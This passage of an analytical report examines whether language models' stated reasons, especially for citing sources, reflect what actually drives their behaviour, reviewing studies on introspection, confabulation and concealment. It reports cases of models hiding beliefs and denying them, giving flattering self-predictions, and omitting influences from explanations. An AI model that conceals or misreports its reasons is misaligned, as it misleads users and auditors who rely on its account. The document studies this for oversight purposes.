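Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models and found that a model can act on a preference long before it can report it. Early in training, the weights in Qwen3-32B's choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well but never gave accurate reports, and the reports of the 4B and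 8B models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

In Qwen3-32B, information about the preferences had moved to earlier layers by the time the model's reports became accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that put information into words can use it only if it is stored early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more accurate than when they trained all 40.

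They also measured which parts of a model's added training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between the two was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 matched models with inaccurate ones. A developer might use such a test to judge a report without knowing the true weights, but users and publishers have no access to the model's internals.

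### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers can ask a model whether removing part of the prompt would change its answer, rather than asking it for weights. They can then remove that part and check whether the answer changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer such questions. The removable part was a hint in a multiple-choice question, an instruction framing a personal conflict in the first or third person, or a description of the user's role in a request that the model might refuse.

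The correct answers used for training described how the original model behaved. But the training also changed the model's behaviour slightly, which made some of these answers out of date. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in the three tasks. The model had learned to describe its current behaviour, even though it was trained on descriptions of its earlier behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

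The effect appeared only when the training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the original model better. The researchers then applied activation patching, the method van Dort and Heuss used to study citing, to the hint task. When they copied internal values from one prompt to another, the model's answer and explanation tended to shift together (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty). These results are encouraging for developers who want explanations to stay accurate as a model changes, but Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue.

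Without such training, even large models make simple mistakes about themselves. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine types of question about their own behaviour. In one example, a misleading addition to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models predicted that it would make no difference. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five programs did.

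As with denials of influence, a model whose answers rarely change can be right most of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than a simple rule of this kind.

A model can also write the edit itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models classify a text, such as a film review, then change it as little as possible so that they would classify it differently. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Part of this improvement may come from skill at editing. Changing "excellent" to "terrible" would change almost any competent model's classification of a review, so a model can make that edit without any information about how it classifies texts.

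Kalyvas and colleagues found that asking models for the key evidence behind their classifications made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. When the models had to identify this evidence first, their edits overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important but were less likely to change the models' own answers.

### Would another model do as well?

A model can give a correct self-report without any special knowledge of itself. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will cite a government page over a blog. If a different model would have made the same prediction about it, general knowledge of how language models behave was enough. Researchers can test for self-knowledge by checking whether a model predicts its own choices better than another model with the same information does.

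Zeng and colleagues did not find this advantage consistently. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made models from three open-weight families better at predicting their own behaviour. But after training, Qwen could sometimes predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. How well a model predicted behaviour seemed to depend at least as much on its general capability as on which model it was predicting.

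Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a similar conclusion with twelve models and nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The models saw the exact test questions and predicted how often they would show each behaviour under different conditions. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24. When the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance.

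The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35, but averaging has an unfair advantage because it cancels out individual errors. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Asking models about themselves did clearly make their answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

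There is also evidence that models have some information about their own behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar patient, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong.

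The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The Claude models' own explanations eliminated 30.2% of the errors, and the replacements eliminated 28.0%. Across the five families, about nine tenths of the benefit came from information that a model from another family could also provide.

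Even this small advantage might not require self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over earlier work in which models trained to predict themselves did better than other models trained to predict them. Critics replied that models are good at predicting any similar model, and a model is most similar to itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own internal processes better than more capable models could, but also that they explained other models better when those models resembled them. A stricter control would therefore use a very similar model, such as another version of the same one.

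The two sets of results may be compatible because the studies asked different questions. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model behaves in some way across many situations, while Mayne and colleagues asked for the reason behind one answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model has to compute each answer but never represents an overall rate in any single computation. If so, a model might be slightly better at reporting why it cited one page than at reporting its general citation habits. Neither study tested this with sources.

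### How well outsiders can predict citations

*Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) provides a benchmark that a model's predictions of its own citations would have to beat. The study used answers to 229 questions from ten engines, each of which received five fixed sources in its prompt. The researchers measured each source's share of an answer by counting the words in the sentences that cited it, giving some positions in the answer more weight than others. Various programs then read the question and the sources and predicted how the sources would rank by share. Both researchers work for a company in this market.

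| Basis for the ranking | Average rank correlation with actual shares |
|---|---|
| Order of the sources in the prompt | 0.131 |
| Existing programs that rank pages by relevance | 0.341 to 0.452 |
| A small model that the researchers trained for this task | 0.542 to 0.549 |
| The three best general-purpose decision models | 0.575 to 0.578 |
| What the other engines cited for the same question | 0.704 |

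Bajemon and Rochet did not ask any engine to predict its own citations. If an engine did so and scored 0.58, publishers would learn no more from asking it than from using an outside model. A score well above that would be more interesting, but the engine might still be predicting what engines generally cite, since the last row shows that they share much of the pattern. The researchers would also need to check whether the engine's predictions fitted its own citations better than its rivals'. Some of the difference between engines may be noise, which no engine could predict.

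### From listed attributes to real web pages

Fine-tuned models can sometimes accurately report how much weight they give each attribute when the attributes are clearly defined and vary independently. In real candidate sources, though, attributes tend to occur together. If the pages by experts are also always the longest, a model's citations can't show whether it values expertise, as it reports, or only length.

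The prompts in these experiments also listed the attributes to consider. When a user asks why an engine cited a page, the model has to select which features to mention. Its explanation may omit the page's position in the list, even if the model could give position a reasonable weight when asked about it.

The model usually has no information about how the search system chose the candidate sources, so even an accurate report of its weights would cover only its choice among them. A publisher could follow that report exactly and still get no citations if the search system never passes its pages to the model.

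The training method may apply to citations better than the existing results. A developer could randomly assign dates, author details and positions to candidate sources, estimate the weights from the model's citations, and train the model to report them. The improvement Plunkett and colleagues found for untrained preferences suggests this could work. But when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the developer would have to measure the weights again afterwards.

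### Reading internal activity instead

Researchers can also bypass the model's own account and try to translate its internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more attention to monitoring internal activity, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in some of its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

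Such a tool might show that a model was attending to a publisher's name when it added a link, even if its justification mentioned only accuracy. But the translation could be plausible and wrong, so a researcher would still have to change the publisher's name and see whether the model cited the page less often.

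## What does a gap between stated reasons and behaviour show?

Suppose an answer engine gives accuracy and author expertise as its reasons for citing pages. A researcher tests its model on a fixed list of pages and finds that deleting an author's biography doesn't change how often the model cites that page, but moving the page from the top of the list to the bottom cuts its citations by a third. A gap like this has at least six possible explanations, and only one involves the model hiding something.

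### Gaps that come from the comparison

The experiment may have measured the wrong thing, because a biography is only one sign of expertise. The model may judge expertise from the text or the website's name, which stayed the same. If so, the gap should change when the researcher tests expertise in another way. She could also tell the model to prefer experts and repeat the experiment. If deleting the biography still makes no difference, the experiment probably couldn't have detected a preference for experts. This check would also help reveal a restricted range, where all the candidate pages have expert authors.

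Researchers can also mismeasure what the model says. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers to multiple-choice questions. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A ten-point gap between stated reasons and behaviour could therefore come from the choice of classifier.

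The search software can't be responsible for the gap in the example, because the model chose from a fixed list. It could also be the cause of a gap in an engine's logs, but then the gap should disappear when the model is given a fixed list.

The gap may also arise because the question is broader than the choice. Expertise matters more for medical advice than for a page about weeds, and a question about good sources in general covers both. If so, the gap should narrow when the researcher asks about sources on weeds, and narrow again when she asks about the actual candidate pages. If she also changes the choice task, she won't know which change narrowed the gap.

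### Gaps that come from the model

A model may state a norm when the researcher wanted a description of its behaviour. "What makes a source worth citing?" can mean "What should a model cite?", and accuracy and expertise are sensible answers to that. The researcher can ask separately which pages the model should cite and which it will cite, and explain that she will compare the second answer with its citations. If only the second answer takes a page's position into account, the model could predict its behaviour but hadn't originally been asked to.

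If both answers leave out position, the model may have had no information about position's effect on its choice when it wrote the explanations. Psychologists call such explanations confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, defines this as answering a question without access to the answer and with no intention to deceive. A model that confabulates should explain its choices no better than another model could, and rewording the question shouldn't help much.

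Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a guessing game in which a model can report a choice it never made. The user tells the model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number several turns later. Suppose the software always takes the model's highest-scoring word until the last reply, and only then picks words at random. Replaying the game can produce different numbers even though the model's internal state was identical every time until the last question, so the model can't have settled on a different number in each game. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where researchers mistake a later report for evidence of an earlier choice or reason.

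Citations differ from this game because the model did cite the page, so something caused the choice. But when explaining the choice afterwards, the model may still generate a new reason instead of reporting that cause.

The last explanation is concealment, where the model represents the effect of position but leaves it out of its explanation. Whether it mentions position should then depend on the consequences of doing so. Shkolnikov proposes comparing false denials with false confessions. A simulated trader that has used inside information can keep its gains by denying it, but one that hasn't used inside information gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a model favours only the false denial, the profit is probably part of the reason.

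A similar test for citations would tell the model the consequences of its explanation only after it has chosen a source. The researcher could make two copies of the conversation at that point, then tell the model in one that the user will reject any explanation that mentions the source's position, and in the other that the user welcomes such explanations. If she instead forbade the use of position before the choice, the model might deny using it only because it assumed it had followed the instruction.

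A model that mentions position only when the user welcomes that explanation may just be writing what the user wants to read. To test for concealment, the researcher would need to include some choices that position affected and some that it didn't. If the model mentions position equally often for both, it isn't tracking whether position affected its choice, so it has nothing to conceal. It would show evidence of concealment if it reported the effect of position accurately when the user welcomed that explanation and denied the effect when the user didn't.

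### Why a gap doesn't establish a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is not lying if it has come to believe this, or if it learned the sentence as a reflex. By this definition, a false explanation of a citation is a lie only if the model represents the real reason.

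Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide a belief and checked that the belief appeared in their reasoning. One model acted on a belief that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. When the user asked whether it knew their gender, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny it, then denied it in its answer. This is strong evidence of concealment because the belief affects the model's behaviour, appears in its reasoning and contradicts its answer. No experiment on how models choose sources has produced similar evidence.

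Without readable reasoning, lies are much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that used models' internal activity or word probabilities. When models were prompted to lie, the detectors' median accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the 13 trained models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

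Hao and colleagues' experiment, which inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, comes closer to showing concealment than a gap alone does. The models could at least sometimes read the text that influenced them, since one described the instruction in its private "think" section when it acknowledged the influence. When models gave unrelated reasons instead, the researchers found strong internal activity of kinds associated with sycophancy and deception, which they interpret as a systematic pattern. This evidence is suggestive at best, because detectors based on internal activity did poorly in Cooney and colleagues' tests. The inserted thoughts about hating humans may also have contributed to the activity.

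Young found that models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in their answers in only 28.6%, and suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. These figures come from a keyword count, and answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway. A researcher could check whether answers leave out harmless details just as often. If they do, the omissions may reflect brevity.

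Models also don't seem to consistently hide whatever looks bad. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, models disclosed hateful reasons less often than plausible ones. But Young cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A gap between a model's stated reasons and its citations doesn't show that the model is concealing its real reasons, though concealment is possible. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that what the other party knew could affect a model's preference for a false statement.

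### Why the cause may not matter to the user

One objection is that whether the model was confabulating or lying matters little to the person reading its explanation. Someone who trusts a page because the engine praised its author's expertise has been misled either way if expertise had no effect on the citation. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, includes explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer, whatever their cause. Shkolnikov, who wants to reserve stronger claims for stronger evidence, also accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm without intent.

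The objection is right about the harm. A company misleads its users if it presents its engine's explanations as the reasons for its citations while knowing that the explanations leave out an important driver. This is true regardless of what the model represents.

An instruction that stops a model from mentioning a factor, but not from using it, makes matters worse by removing the evidence an auditor would look for. When Jinadu and colleagues used the milder of their two instructions to ignore prestige, mentions of authority across all eight models fell by more than half. But in the three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, swapping papers' credentials changed slightly more recommendations than it had without the instruction.

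| Model | Changed after swap, no instruction | Changed after swap, milder instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 28.8% |

None of these increases was significant on its own, and the combined increase of 3.9 points (p = 0.02) is modest evidence that the instruction backfired. Still, an auditor who read only the justifications would think these models had improved, when they may have become slightly worse.

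The cause of the gap matters when a developer tries to close it. Rewarding honesty might help if the model can report what drove its citations but conceals it. If the model has no access to that information, it might respond to the same reward by mentioning the source's position every time, which would be no more informative than never mentioning it.

### What people know about their own reasons

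Psychologists have found similar gaps in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to judge the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

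Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing their own thinking. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read about a job applicant, rated her on four qualities and said how each of five details had affected their ratings. The details included her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Observers who had not read the application guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

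For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For the other three qualities, the participants' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the observers were about equally inaccurate. Each correlation is based on only five details, so the exact figures aren't reliable. But the participants' reports closely matched the observers' guesses for all four qualities, whether or not the reports were accurate.

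Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the statistical tests were inappropriate and that no evidence could have disproved the theory, according to a summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. That distinction matters for theories of introspection, but an auditor who asks why a model cited a source wants to know the cause.

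Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Those people would have been concealing a factor they knew about, so even this classic example doesn't distinguish lack of access from concealment.

The best evidence that people know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people saw the same choices and were paid to estimate the weights accurately, but their correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Participants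 therefore seem to have had some information that their choices didn't reveal.

Both sets of results can be right. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes and told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, while the shoppers had no reason to think about position. Models may likewise explain their choices more accurately when a researcher lists the attributes for them.

### When stated reasons and behaviour agree

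Nisbett and Wilson count a report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. They note that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can report with some accuracy how much weight they give to different factors, but suggest that these professionals are repeating rules they learned in training.

A model that says it cites relevant pages may be right even if it has no information about its own choices. Relevance is standard advice about citing, so the model would give this answer anyway, and the answer is broadly true of almost any model connected to a good search engine. To test for self-knowledge, a researcher needs cases where the standard advice doesn't describe the model's behaviour, such as a model that prefers older pages. Plunkett and colleagues created such cases by training models on random preferences.

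A model's stated reasons may also match its behaviour on one task but not on another. In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, swapping credentials changed 15.7% of recommendations for papers on attention mechanisms and 57.8% for papers on text summarisation. Some of these changes are noise, but an explanation that prestige has little effect on the model's recommendations could be about right for the first topic and badly wrong for the second.

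### Why researchers say they cite

Researchers' reasons for citing papers sound much like the ones models give. Hu and Wu (2015), in *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data*, asked 198 people about reasons for citing others' papers and let them choose several.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quality of the content | 81% |
| Similar topic | 80% |
| Popularity of the author | 46% |
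| Hoping to publish in the same journal | 32% |
| Copied from another paper's references without reading | 11% |
| Author reviews for a journal they hope to publish in | 10% |

The respondents found the survey online, and 58% came from management, so they don't represent researchers in general. The wording is also ambiguous. The questionnaire asked why others' papers get cited, but Hu and Wu present the answers as respondents' reasons for their own citations. Some people may have been describing their colleagues, which would make unflattering motives easier to report. 65% of respondents also said they had seen good papers receive few or no citations while weaker ones received more.

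Other evidence suggests that many citations have little to do with what influenced the author. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) reports a survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which authors assessed 17,154 citations, 54% of which had little or no influence on them. It also cites earlier studies that classified up to half of citations as perfunctory and up to 40% as attempts to persuade. *How and Why do Researchers Reference Data?* (Lafia, Thomer and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar conflict. Authors in one earlier study said they considered a paper's recency, topic and ease of use, but in another study, strategic motives were more common than judgements of quality.

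These findings don't show that the 81% were wrong about themselves, because an author can cite an excellent paper that had no influence on the work, and the surveys had different respondents and questions. People, like models, may give more flattering answers to general questions about good sources than to questions about particular citations.

The comparison between people and models has limits. Researchers have careers to protect and reviewers to please, but a model has no similar incentive unless its training or instructions create one. Models also learn from text in which people explain their citations, so people and models may both mention quality yet choose sources differently.

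Self-knowledge is harder to establish in a model than in a person, because similar language models may predict one another well. In Morris and colleagues' study, by contrast, observers who resembled the participant in traits such as age and background were no better at estimating how much weight the participant gave each factor. However, a researcher can rerun a model's choice hundreds of times with one detail changed, which isn't possible with a shopper's first choice of stockings.

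### What an auditor, a publisher and a reader can conclude

If a factor changes a model's citations but the model's justifications rarely mention it, an auditor can report that the justifications are an unreliable way to detect that factor's influence in that model and task. To report that the model is concealing the influence, the auditor would also need evidence that the model represents it. If the justifications do mention the factor, the auditor should still test other tasks. After a developer tells the model to ignore a factor, the auditor needs to repeat the behavioural test.

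If a well-designed experiment shows that a stated criterion has no effect, a publisher has good reason not to spend money on it. A factor that did have an effect may still not bring more citations, because the deployed engine may never retrieve the page. If relevance is one of the model's stated reasons and experiments confirm that it matters, the publisher can act on this, but could have learned it without asking the model.

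A reader can open a cited page and check whether it has the qualities the explanation mentions, but this doesn't show whether those qualities affected the citation. The faithfulness of the explanation also doesn't determine whether the page is right.
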